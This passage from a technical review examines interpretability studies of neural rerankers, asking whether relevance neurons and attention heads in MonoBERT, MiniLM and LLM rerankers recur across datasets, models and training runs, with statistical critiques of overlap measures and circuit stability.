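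Ablating a few selected heads, by replacing their outputs with mean values, noticeably changed the rankings. The paper reports that removing even one head can have a large impact, especially with negative roles. This is compatible with the small patching effects, because ablation also removes functions of the head that are unrelated to the role. But some removals made the model slightly more confident in the correct answer under a positive role, and most of the changes concerned irrelevant passages. The heads evidently affect the model's judgment, but not in the way a simple relevance detector would.

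Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) patched LLMs to study how the models judge relevance. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2025) reports their findings: early layers extract information from the query and the document, middle layers process relevance according to the instructions, and certain heads in later layers output the judgment. If so, the heads whose attention is best for ranking may not be the ones that output the judgment.

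### Search features in fine-tuned LLMs

Chowdhury and colleagues instead probed four LLMs of 7 to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on MS MARCO to output relevance scores, to find out which classical search features the models represent. In each layer, they averaged the token vectors after the feed-forward step and trained a linear regression to predict one feature at a time. They use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of these vectors, not feed-forward hidden units.

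The measure is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variation that the regression predicts on new data. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reranker were:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Decodable ($R^2$ above 0.85 in some layer) | number and share of query terms found in the passage; mean term frequency divided by passage length; variance of TF × IDF |
| Not clearly decodable | BM25; sum and maximum of term frequency divided by passage length; sum and maximum of TF × IDF; passage length |

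The model's vectors thus contain good information about how much of the query a passage covers. The missing features are harder to interpret. For a given query, the sum of the length-adjusted term frequencies is their mean multiplied by the number of query terms, so it is odd that the probe recovered the mean and not the sum. The failure may be due more to the regression than to the model. A negative $R^2$ means only that the regression predicts worse than a constant guess, but Chowdhury and colleagues read negative values as negative correlations.

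The linear probe's failure to find a BM25 score also does not contradict the BM25-like circuit in MiniLM. BM25 combines its parts nonlinearly, and a model could use those parts without storing the final score in a form that a linear probe can find in an average over all tokens.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the decoded information. As a partial check, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much the coordinates associated with the decodable features contributed to the ranking. These groups reached the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 query-passage pairs for the smaller Llama 2 model and in 84 for the larger one. The coordinates therefore matter for the output, but the researchers checked only the last layer and did not remove any coordinates.

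### Neurons for relevant and irrelevant context

The closest LLM counterpart to the search for relevance neurons in MonoBERT is work on neurons in retrieval-augmented models, which use retrieved documents to answer questions. These models generate answers rather than rank documents, so the neurons found in them are at most candidates for relevance neurons in a reranker.

In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct about 400 questions from HotpotQA, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They scored every feed-forward neuron by

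$$A(n;q,d)=\big(v(q,d)-v(q)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(y\mid q,d,v_\alpha)}{\partial v_\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $v(q)$ is the neuron's activation with the question alone, $v(q,d)$ is its activation with the document added, and $v_\alpha$ moves from the first value to the second. $P$ is the probability of the model's prediction $y$. Unlike NIG, this score changes one neuron at a time and not the whole input. Its baseline is also more natural than padding, because it isolates what the document adds.

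The first selection gave 7,380 neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists. The shared neurons make up 85% of the first list and 89% of the second. Two random selections of these sizes from the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons would share about 110. Most of the selected neurons therefore seem to respond to the presence of a document, or to the question, rather than to whether the document is relevant.

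The contrast with the nearly separate sets in MonoBERT-large is partly expected, because here a neuron's high score for relevant documents does not rule out a high score for irrelevant ones. The overlap also depends on the cut-off. The final lists of 130 neurons each share only 30, leaving 100 specific to relevant documents and 100 specific to irrelevant ones.

The neurons specific to relevant documents were most common around layer 15, and the other two groups in layers 29 to 31. Lee and colleagues used these locations to choose which parts of the model to retrain so that it handles irrelevant documents better. The retrained model answered 68.5% of questions correctly on average over five datasets, compared with 63.7% when random neurons were used to choose the layers. In the second training stage, leaving out the separate updates to the selected neurons lowered accuracy only to 68.2%, whereas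 leaving out the updates to whole layers lowered it to 61.8%. The neurons were thus useful mainly for finding the right layers, and the experiment does not show that the model needs these particular neurons to recognise a relevant document.

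## Do the same neurons recur across queries and datasets?

If some neurons handle relevance in general, they should score high on financial and medical questions as well as on web searches. How much the top-scoring neurons from two datasets should overlap is less obvious, because the two sets share a few neurons by chance, and noise in the scores reduces the overlap even when the model uses the same neurons on both datasets.

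### What chance and noise predict

BERT-large has 98,304 feed-forward hidden units, so a top-1% set holds 983 of them. Two random sets of that size share on average

$$\frac{983^2}{98{,}304}\approx 9.8$$

neurons, with a standard deviation of about 3. An overlap of 30 would therefore be far above chance, although it is only 3% of each set. For six random sets, the expected number of neurons in all six is about one ten-millionth.

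This calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to score high. If the top neurons of all datasets were in the same two layers for a reason unrelated to relevance, random draws from the 8,192 neurons in those layers would share 118. A fair baseline should therefore match the layers of the top neurons, as the random control in the removal experiment did.

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose 983 core neurons matter equally on every dataset, and each enters a dataset's top set with probability $p$, independently of the other datasets. Neurons that vary from one dataset to the next fill the remaining places.

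| Probability $p$ | Core shared by two datasets | Jaccard similarity of the two sets | Core shared by all six | Core in at least four of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.82 | 74% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.47 | 26% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.14 | 1.6% | 34% |

At $p=0.8$, the intersection of six datasets keeps only about 26% of the core neurons, even though the model uses the same neurons on every dataset. At $p=0.5$, it keeps only about 15 of the 983.

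A majority rule would be less strict than an intersection. At $p=0.8$, 90% of the core neurons are in at least four of the six top sets, while with six random sets an average of only 0.015 neurons would meet that threshold. The neuron studies of rerankers used intersections and averages instead.

### What intersections, averages and Jaccard similarity hide

An intersection treats the neuron ranked 984th the same as the one ranked last. It also shrinks with every dataset added, so an intersection over six datasets is not comparable to one over eight. A single unusual dataset can leave the intersection empty.

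Averaging across datasets always produces a full fusion set, whether or not the datasets agree, so the size of the set doesn't show whether the same neurons recur. Averaging over queries can also hide a lack of recurrence, because a neuron with extreme scores on a few queries can have the same mean as one with moderate scores on all of them.

Vast and colleagues did not report how often their top neurons rank high for individual queries, so it is still an open question whether the same neurons recur across queries. In large language models, choosing a new set of attention heads for each query improved the ranking only slightly.

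Jaccard similarity gives lower numbers than many readers expect. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their members, their similarity is

$$J=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

Two sets that share half their members have a similarity of 0.33. Similarity also falls when the sets differ in size, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller one.

### The recurring core of MonoBERT-large

In 2024, Vast and colleagues compared the top sets of neurons in MonoBERT-large for the "relevant" label across eight datasets: MS MARCO, FiQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ, TREC-Covid, NFCorpus, TREC-News and Robust04. For the "non-relevant" label, they used six of these, leaving out FiQA and BioASQ. They intersected the sets in pairs and all together, and found a group of neurons for each label that recurred across all the datasets. They concluded that the neurons for relevance do not depend on the dataset.

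The paper plots the overlaps as curves and does not state how many neurons each group contains, but the removal experiment gives a lower limit. At the strictest cut-off, 0.01%, each top set holds only 22 of the 221,184 neurons. Removing the neurons shared by all datasets at this cut-off changed the rankings slightly for both labels, so neither shared set was empty. At least one neuron must therefore be in the top 22 for "relevant" on all eight datasets, and at least one in the top 22 for "non-relevant" on all six, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

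However, these units may not distinguish relevant passages from the others. The fusion sets favour units that make this distinction, but these sets probably shared no units at this cut-off. The units that recur most strongly may therefore resemble unit $k$ in the earlier example, which pushes the model towards the same prediction for every passage.

At 0.1%, removing the units common to the fusion sets changed the scores slightly. MonoBERT-large therefore seems to have some units that both recur and discriminate, but they are not at the very top of every list.

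### Three rerankers on six unfamiliar collections

In 2026, Vast and colleagues repeated the comparison with the pairwise score on three models. They used the four TREC-DL datasets and six from other domains.

In MiniLM, the intersection over the six out-of-domain datasets had about as many units in each layer as the fusion set. The fusion set is always full, so nearly the same units must have ranked at the top on every dataset. In both MonoBERTs, the intersection was nearly empty.

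By the calculation above, if MiniLM's intersection kept 80% of a full set, each core neuron would have to enter the top set with a probability of about 0.96 on each dataset. For MonoBERT, the probability would be about 0.5. Two datasets would then still share a quarter of their top neurons, which is 25 times as many as chance predicts. The models differ a great deal, but MonoBERT could still use some of the same neurons across datasets even though its six-way intersection is nearly empty.

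The few units left in MonoBERT-large's intersection include attention heads in at least five layers. One percent of the model's 384 heads is fewer than four, so heads and neurons were apparently ranked together in a single list. Heads may therefore be overrepresented among the units that recur, which would not be surprising because a head's score sums over its whole attention pattern, while a neuron's score covers only one hidden unit.

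All three models were more consistent within the training domain. The attention routes with the highest average scores over the four TREC-DL sets were much the same as the routes important on all four. But these sets contain the same kind of data, and a route is more likely to be important on all of four sets than on all of six. If a route had an independent probability of $p=0.8$ of being important on each set, it would have a 41% chance of being important on all of four sets and a 26% chance on all of six.

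Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM's consistency comes from its pre-training. MiniLM learned to reproduce a larger model's attention, which may have led to regular patterns. The MonoBERTs were trained on masked words with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and this may have made them more redundant. MonoBERT-base fits this explanation because it has the same depth as MiniLM but behaves like MonoBERT-large.

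### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Both studies cover MonoBERT-large, yet the first emphasises a core common to all datasets and the second reports almost none. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in MonoBERT-large | 221,184 outputs of linear maps | 98,304 feed-forward hidden units and 384 heads |
| Score | separate for each label | relevant passage against non-relevant passage |
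| In-domain data | TREC-DL 2019 | TREC-DL 2019 to 2022 |
| Out-of-domain data | seven datasets | six of the seven, without TREC-News |
| FiQA and BioASQ | only for "relevant" | in all comparisons |
| Strictest cut-off | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The choice of datasets is unlikely to explain the difference. Vast and colleagues left out TREC-News in 2026 because its "queries" are whole documents. The older pool was therefore larger and more varied, which should have made its intersection smaller, not larger.

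The score is a better explanation. A unit like $k$ can recur on the 2024 list for one label, but its pairwise score is close to zero. So the newer sets are more like the older fusion sets, which also seem to have shared few units.

The wider definition of a neuron may also have helped because, unlike the narrower one, it includes the outputs that write to BERT's outlier dimensions. These units could rank high on every dataset without having much to do with relevance.

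The effect of sampling is harder to assess. The pairwise score needs a non-relevant passage for every query, so the newer study had to use unjudged passages for FiQA and BioASQ. Its selection of queries and passages affected NFCorpus and Natural Questions most. Vast and colleagues argue that this has little effect on their findings because they used many datasets. That argument works for averages, but a single badly sampled dataset can leave no neurons in an intersection. Recomputing the intersection with each dataset left out in turn would show whether this happened.

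The two findings can also both be true, because a core of 20 neurons would be far more than chance predicts but only about 2% of a full set of 983. But the newer result does contradict the broader claim that the neurons MonoBERT-large uses for relevance do not depend on the dataset.

### The claim of special out-of-domain neurons

Both studies also report neurons that matter only outside the training domain. In 2024, Vast and colleagues intersected the top sets of neurons from all out-of-domain datasets, and the intersection shrank when they added MS MARCO. They took this as a sign that two further sets of neurons, one for each label, are dedicated to out-of-domain predictions.

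But adding a dataset to an intersection can never make it larger:

$$\mathrm{Inter}_t(O\cup\{\mathrm{MS\ MARCO}\})=\mathrm{Inter}_t(O)\cap\mathrm{Top}_t(\mathrm{MS\ MARCO})\subseteq\mathrm{Inter}_t(O)$$

Here $O$ is the pool of out-of-domain datasets. At $p=0.8$, adding any dataset removes about a fifth of the remaining core neurons, even if the model processes all domains the same way. The lost neurons would then look specific to the original datasets.

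The right control is to add another out-of-domain dataset in place of MS MARCO. For example, the intersection of six of the seven out-of-domain datasets might contain 100 neurons. If adding the seventh left 80 and adding MS MARCO instead left 50, the additional loss of 30 would be some evidence for a difference between domains. If both left 80, there would be no additional loss to explain. Repeating this with each of the seven datasets as the one added would show how much the loss normally varies.

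The 2026 version of the claim has the same weakness. Vast and colleagues compared the neurons shared by six out-of-domain datasets with those shared by all ten datasets. At $p=0.8$, adding four datasets would remove 59% of the surviving core neurons even if the domains did not differ. The loss would be smaller if the four TREC-DL sets tend to miss the same neurons, which is likely because they are so similar.

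The paper describes the neurons for in-domain and out-of-domain predictions as disjoint, but it also notes that the neurons shared by all datasets are a subset of those shared by the out-of-domain datasets. The only disjoint groups are the neurons that stay in the intersection when in-domain data is included and those that drop out, which are disjoint by definition.

The losses occurred in layers 0 and 3 of MonoBERT-base, the feed-forward neurons of layers 2 and 3 of MonoBERT-large, and its heads in layers 14, 15, 19, 21 and 22. Vast and colleagues infer from the heads that domains may differ more in the information the model moves than in how it transforms that information. However, both MonoBERT intersections were already nearly empty, so some of these layers may have lost only one or two units. If a layer has two units and loses one, its Jaccard similarity drops to 0.5.

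A neuron dedicated to unfamiliar data should also score clearly lower on MS MARCO, but the definition in the two studies does not require this. For example, a neuron ranked 980th on all out-of-domain datasets and 990th on MS MARCO counts as out-of-domain, although its rank hardly changes.

### Overlaps between pairs of datasets

Pairwise overlaps are better evidence because they always compare two datasets, so the overlap doesn't shrink simply because more datasets are included. If MonoBERT-large has out-of-domain neurons, two out-of-domain datasets should share more top neurons with each other than either shares with MS MARCO.

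With all datasets included, Vast and colleagues saw no clear difference in the number of shared neurons between pairs of out-of-domain datasets and pairs with MS MARCO. A difference appeared only when they left out NFCorpus and Robust04. Every remaining out-of-domain pair then shared more neurons than any pair with MS MARCO, for both labels.

The choice of which datasets to omit weakens this result, because there are 21 ways to leave out two of seven and the paper gives no independent reason for this one. The number of remaining datasets is also small. For "non-relevant" there are only four (MS MARCO, Natural Questions, TREC-Covid and TREC-News), so the separation rests on three pairs that include MS MARCO and three that don't. One of four datasets may well stand apart from the others for many reasons. If each were equally likely to do so, it would be MS MARCO a quarter of the time, or a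 sixth of the time with the six datasets for "relevant".

Shared subject matter may also increase some of the overlaps. TREC-Covid and BioASQ are both biomedical, so they could share neurons because their vocabulary is similar rather than because both are outside the training domain.

Noise could also have produced this pattern. A dataset with few queries or judgments has a less reliable top set, which lowers its overlap with every other dataset. If the scores for MS MARCO, NFCorpus and Robust04 were the noisiest, leaving out NFCorpus and Robust04 would make the remaining out-of-domain datasets look more alike and MS MARCO look different from them. The paper does not examine how reliable each dataset's top set is.

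The 2024 removal experiment comes closest to a causal test. It compared removing the units shared by all datasets with removing the units shared by all out-of-domain datasets, a larger group that contains the first plus the supposed out-of-domain units. Removing the larger group did not do more damage to rankings outside the training domain, although it should have if the extra units mattered there. On LoTTE, the benchmark with five unfamiliar domains, removing the larger "non-relevant" group lowered performance by 8.4%, and removing the smaller one lowered it by 8.7%. Removing either group of "relevant" units improved the score by less than half a percent.

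At the 0.01% cut-off, removing either group gave identical results on both benchmarks, so the groups were presumably the same. The most strongly recurring neurons are therefore not specific to unfamiliar data. Out-of-domain neurons could still exist further down the lists, with effects too small for this experiment to detect, but neither study provides good evidence for them.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

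Research on circuits in other language models gives some idea of how much a selection can vary when only the sample changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated a circuit search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using simple tasks such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The search scores the connections between components, called edges, with an approximation to patching based on integrated gradients, and then selects the most important ones.

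To measure sampling noise, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original examples and ran the whole search on each one. They sampled with replacement, so each dataset repeated some examples and left out others.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity | Edges shared if circuits are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72% |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 88% |
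| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

More than a quarter of the edges thus changed when only the sample did. Entirely new datasets gave more similar circuits than resampled ones, which is odd because new datasets also contain sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the paraphrasing test left out the verb task, so the averages cover slightly different experiments and the three numbers should not be used to rank the causes.

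The researchers also used patching to measure the exact effect of each edge on single inputs in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the faster gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model's behaviour and some from the approximation.

Averaging reduces both parts but does not remove them. If each neuron's score had a standard deviation across queries equal to its mean, averaging over 50 independent queries would leave a standard error of 14% of the mean. An error of that size would hardly affect a neuron scoring five times the cut-off for the top set, but it could easily change which of the many neurons near the cut-off are included.

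The choice of settings made even more difference in some cases. On a task in which Llama has to continue a range of years, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 0.19 and 0.20, but their Jaccard similarity was only 0.086, which Méloux and colleagues describe as almost disjoint. The circuits must therefore have shared three edges, or 30% of the smaller one. Because they differed in size, their similarity could not have exceeded 0.36.

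One proposed, tentative standard calls a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.8 share 89% of their members. MiniLM might meet this standard, given how well its top sets agree across datasets, but nobody has published the calculation.

### Methods that vary less

The scoring formula causes some of the noise. The circuit search above multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path, whereas conductance, the basis of NIG, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step.

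A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that two separate branches, $y_1$ and $y_2$, add to the output, and that both go from 0 to 1 as the input moves along the path:

| Branch | Activation at point $t$ | Contribution to the output | Actual change | Total change times average gradient | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_1=t^2$ | $y_1^2$ | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | $y_2=t$ | $0.8\,y_2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

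The older formula ranks the branches in the wrong order. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that conductance always ranks branches of this kind correctly. For each task, they then drew four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each sample, and compared the circuits in pairs. They did this for two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with the older formula, and often more, while reproducing the models' behaviour about equally well.

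That is mildly encouraging for the reranker studies, which already use NIG, but it also means they cannot gain more by switching methods. A larger sample would still help, as would keeping only the neurons selected in a majority of many bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues also suggest penalising components whose scores vary widely across inputs. For relevance neurons, this would favour units that matter for many queries over units with extreme scores on a few.

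### One task, several circuits

Some variation is systematic. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 examples of the same task written in different sentence templates and found each example's circuit separately. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on the other two tasks.

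Sampling noise cannot explain this pattern, because noise would not vary systematically with the template. The researchers conclude that there may be no single circuit for a task that can be phrased in many ways. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into the model's run on another to make a plural verb more likely, but the model favoured the singular.

Some search queries are full questions, such as the one about cooked lentils, and others are strings of keywords. If a reranker processes the two forms differently, differences in relevance neurons between datasets may result more from the form of the queries than from their subject. Researchers could test this by rewriting the questions in one dataset as keywords, keeping the passages the same, and scoring the neurons again.

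### Different circuits with the same behaviour

A different selection does not always mean a different computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They ran each search three times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

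Differences in the circuits' edges did not show that each circuit was specialised for its band. Each band had edges of its own, and rare tokens produced larger circuits, but the edges found in only one band also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeated searches within a single band found different circuits that worked equally well.

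Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. They attribute it to redundancy, because a search that removes edges one by one keeps only one of two interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data can change which one remains.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the same procedure then found differences in the structure and function of their circuits. On the copying task, the procedure could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it may have missed smaller specialisations.

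A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Keeping all outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected edges, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit appears to work on any band. A similar problem could arise in a reranker if researchers tested whole layers or heads to draw conclusions about individual neurons.

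The result does not apply directly to relevance neurons, because the search in this study stops at one of several adequate circuits, while NIG scores every unit in the intact model. With enough data, the NIG ranking for a dataset should stabilize, even in a redundant network. Redundancy would appear as many nearly equal scores around the cut-off, and small differences between datasets could easily reorder them.

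### Noise, redundancy or a change of mechanism

Top sets can differ between datasets for three reasons, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Reason | Two samples from one dataset | Two datasets | Neurons from one dataset, removed on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | differ; agree with more data | differ about as much | as harmful as the other dataset's own |
| Redundancy | differ until the sample is very large | differ, possibly more | about as harmful |
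| Change of mechanism | agree | differ | less harmful |

The middle columns require an estimate of reliability, such as the overlap between top sets from two halves of the same dataset or from bootstrap samples. Vast and colleagues reported neither in the main text of their 2024 paper, and the 2026 study didn't either. It is therefore unclear how much of the MonoBERTs' disagreement between datasets would also occur within a single dataset.

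Such an estimate would take little computation, because anyone who has stored the NIG scores for each pair can resample and average them without running the model again. For 1,000 pairs and 98,304 neurons, the scores take up about 400 megabytes. The resampling should draw whole queries rather than individual pairs, because passages for the same query are not independent.

The reliabilities would also provide a realistic target for the overlap between datasets. In the model with core neurons, two samples from dataset $i$ share a fraction $r_i=p_i^2$ of their top neurons. If the reranker uses the same core on dataset $j$, the two datasets should share

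$$p_i\,p_j=\sqrt{r_i\,r_j}$$

Suppose that two samples from MS MARCO share 49% of their top neurons and two samples from TREC-Covid share 64%. The expected overlap between the datasets is then 56%. An observed overlap of 30% would be a reason to suspect that the neurons differ between the datasets, but an overlap of 55% would not.

The last column requires removing each dataset's top neurons and measuring the ranking on all the other datasets. A small part of this experiment has been done. The neurons that MonoBERT-large used for "non-relevant" predictions on MS MARCO were almost as important on LoTTE, including those outside the other datasets' top sets. The attention patterns that distinguish relevant passages were also similar in and out of domain in all three rerankers. Both results fit noise or redundancy better than a change of mechanism, but LoTTE was not among the datasets used to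 select neurons, so its top neurons are unknown.

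## Do the same components recur across models and training runs?

Within one model, the top neurons for two datasets can be compared by counting how many appear in both lists, because every neuron keeps its number. Separately pre-trained models don't share a numbering, so neuron 517 in layer 6 of one model may be unrelated to neuron 517 in layer 6 of another.

### Why neuron numbers do not carry over

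The feed-forward step sums the contributions of all hidden units, so their order doesn't matter. If two units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes exactly the same output. One layer of MonoBERT-base has 3,072 hidden units, which allow 3,072! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The heads within a layer can swap places in the same way. Pre-training starts from random weights, so chance decides the position of the unit or head that performs each function.

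Head 1.7 is among the ten heads with the highest NIG scores in both MiniLM and MonoBERT-base. Two random lists of ten out of 144 heads share 0.7 heads on average, so this match is about what chance would produce. Hidden units can't be matched one-to-one between models of different widths, since a layer has 1,536 of them in MiniLM, 3,072 in MonoBERT-base and 4,096 in MonoBERT-large.

One alternative is to match units by their activations. Both models process the same text, and for every neuron $i$ in the first model and $j$ in the second, the researcher computes the correlation over all tokens $t$:

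$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(b_j(t)-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_j(t)-\bar b_j)^2}}$$

A neuron's best candidate for a counterpart in another model is the neuron with the highest correlation. Comparing MiniLM with MonoBERT-base requires computing 679 million correlations. With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly similar even when no real counterpart exists, so the result needs a baseline, such as the best match after randomly rotating one model's activations.

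Researchers can also match components by function, using a test that doesn't depend on numbering. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies the same test for heads that help resolve ambiguous words to nine training runs of a small language model, Pythia-14M, to see whether such heads appear at similar places and times. This method works for models of any size, but it can find only the functions for which someone has written a test.

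The coarsest option is to compare stages of processing, since coarse structure may recur even when details don't. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four small language models, trained with different random seeds, that share much of their large-scale structure but differ in its details. However, models can also share stages because of their architecture. Every BERT cross-encoder has to move its evidence to [CLS], because the classifier uses nothing else, so the route and timing of that movement are more informative than the fact that it happens.

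### Fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint

The numbering problem largely disappears when several rerankers start from the same pre-trained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Neuron 517, for example, then starts with the same weights in every run. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights in small steps, and nothing in the procedure makes two neurons likely to swap roles. The runs differ only in the starting weights of the new classifier, the order of the training examples and the units that dropout switches off.

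A neuron's function can change while its number stays the same, so it's necessary to check whether neurons with the same number still match across runs. If neuron 517 in one run correlates more strongly with neuron 517 in the other run than with any other neuron, the numbers are still good labels. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that they will remain so. It tracked neurons with close counterparts in other training runs and found that over 80% of them still had counterparts at later points in pre-training. Fine-tuning a reranker usually takes far fewer steps than pre-training, but it also changes the task.

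### What the three cross-encoders share

MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large come from different pre-training runs, so their components can be compared only by function and stage. All three have matching heads and follow the same sequence of stages. They differ mostly in the last part of the process, where Vast and colleagues found three ways of computing the score.

| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
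|---|---|---|---|
| Matching heads | layers 1 to 10 of 12 | layers 1 to 10 of 12 | mostly layers 9 to 23 of 24 |
| Transfer of relevance information to [CLS] | one to three layers | several layers | several layers |
| Where the model refines the evidence | query and passage tokens | both places | [CLS] |
| Late attention from query to passage | some heads more active on non-relevant passages | spread over many tokens of relevant passages | spread over many tokens of relevant passages |
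| Same top neurons on unfamiliar datasets | mostly | hardly any | hardly any |

Vast and colleagues applied the final classifier to earlier layers of MonoBERT-large. It began to favour one relevance label from the feed-forward output at [CLS] in layers 20 and 21, and from the full [CLS] vector in the next layers. In MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, the attention output arriving at [CLS] was already enough for a usable prediction, so at least part of the relevance computation must have happened at other tokens.

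Any feed-forward neurons that refine relevance would therefore act at [CLS] in the last layers of MonoBERT-large, but at the query and passage tokens in somewhat earlier layers of MiniLM. Scoring neurons by summing over all positions, as both studies by Vast and colleagues do, hides this difference.

Even the matching heads start at different relative depths. They appear almost immediately in the two smaller models but only after more than a third of the layers in MonoBERT-large. If they started at the same relative depth as in the smaller models, they would first appear in MonoBERT-large at about layer 2 or 3.

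### Too many possible causes for three models

Besides distillation, Vast and colleagues attribute these differences to MiniLM's narrow vectors, which leave less room for redundancy. They also suggest that BERT's pre-training on sentence pairs (next-sentence prediction) may have prepared [CLS] to collect evidence in the MonoBERTs. Building the whole signal in one token may also take many layers, so shallower models would have to build part of it in other tokens. They attribute the weakness of MonoBERT-large's matching heads against hard negatives to its simpler loss, binary cross-entropy.

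Each explanation is plausible, but they are hard to test with only three models. If the models differ in some property, one must differ from the other two, and anything else unusual about that model could also be the cause.

| Model that stands apart | Its unusual behaviour | What else is unusual about it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | stable top neurons; quick transfer to [CLS] | distillation, no sentence-pair task, narrowest vectors, fewest parameters, undocumented loss |
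| MonoBERT-large | refinement mainly in [CLS]; leading matching heads fail against hard negatives | 24 layers, widest vectors, most parameters, loss on single passages |
| MonoBERT-base | [CLS] moves towards the verdict from about layer 3 | trained by Vast and colleagues with InfoNCE and seven negatives |

Vast and colleagues write that depth is the only characteristic MiniLM and MonoBERT-base share, and conclude that it probably explains why both refine evidence outside [CLS]. But in the same discussion they note that MonoBERT-base was trained by comparing passages and that MiniLM probably was too, whereas MonoBERT-large was trained to judge each passage separately. The training loss therefore fits the pattern as well as depth does.

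Next-sentence prediction cannot explain the difference between the two MonoBERTs, since both were pretrained with it. It could explain why both take several layers to put information into [CLS], but so could masked-word training or wider vectors. Vast and colleagues leave open why MonoBERT-base relies less on [CLS] than the larger model does.

Vast and colleagues made only one comparison that concerns fine-tuning alone, between MiniLM and the version trained on harder negatives. The negatives may explain why the two models behaved differently, but MiniLM's training loss is undocumented, so the loss may have changed too. They did not compare the two models' top neurons.

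Training MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large with both losses, on the same negatives, would separate the effect of the loss from that of model size. Separating depth from width would require more BERT models that differ in only one of them. Each comparison would also need several runs per model, because with one run each, a difference between models may be no larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

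### One ranker, two matching patterns

*Consistency and Variation in Kernel Neural Ranking Model* (Pyreddy, Ramaseshan and colleagues, 2018) reports that repeated training runs of K-NRM, a ranker that predates BERT rerankers, learned two different matching patterns. K-NRM compares every query word with every document word by the similarity of their embeddings, counts how many pairs fall into each of several similarity ranges, and computes the score from these counts. The two patterns arranged the word pairs differently in the embedding space but worked equally well. Overall accuracy hardly varied between runs, although the rankings for individual queries did.

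K-NRM has no attention heads or feed-forward layers like BERT's, and its embeddings could change freely in training, so the result doesn't predict how much two MonoBERTs would differ. It does show that equal accuracy isn't evidence that two models work the same way.

The average overlap between models could be misleading if the models fall into distinct groups. Suppose ten rerankers form two groups of five, and their sets of top neurons overlap by 80% within a group and 10% between groups. The average over all 45 pairs is 41%, which looks like moderate stability even though no pair has an overlap close to 41%.

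Later evidence from text classifiers is mixed. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that 40 to 60% of the most important interpretable units, such as the words that receive the most attention, differ between seeds of the same model. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that fine-tuning BERT twice with different initialisations has only a limited effect on word importance scores, though the scores are less consistent for longer sentences. Sharing a pre-trained model may explain the greater agreement, but the results are hard to compare because the first study counts differences among the top units, while the second correlates word scores. Neither study examined neurons inside a reranker, where the inputs are also much longer than single sentences.

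### Attention heads across initialisations

The largest test of whether heads recur, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), uses language models. The researchers trained 50 copies of each of 24 small GPT-like architectures, with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two versions of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small. Copies of the same architecture differed only in their random seed. To avoid the numbering problem, the researchers compared attention weights, which refer to the same tokens in every model.

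For each head $h$ in one reference copy $m$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_{h'}(p)\big)$$

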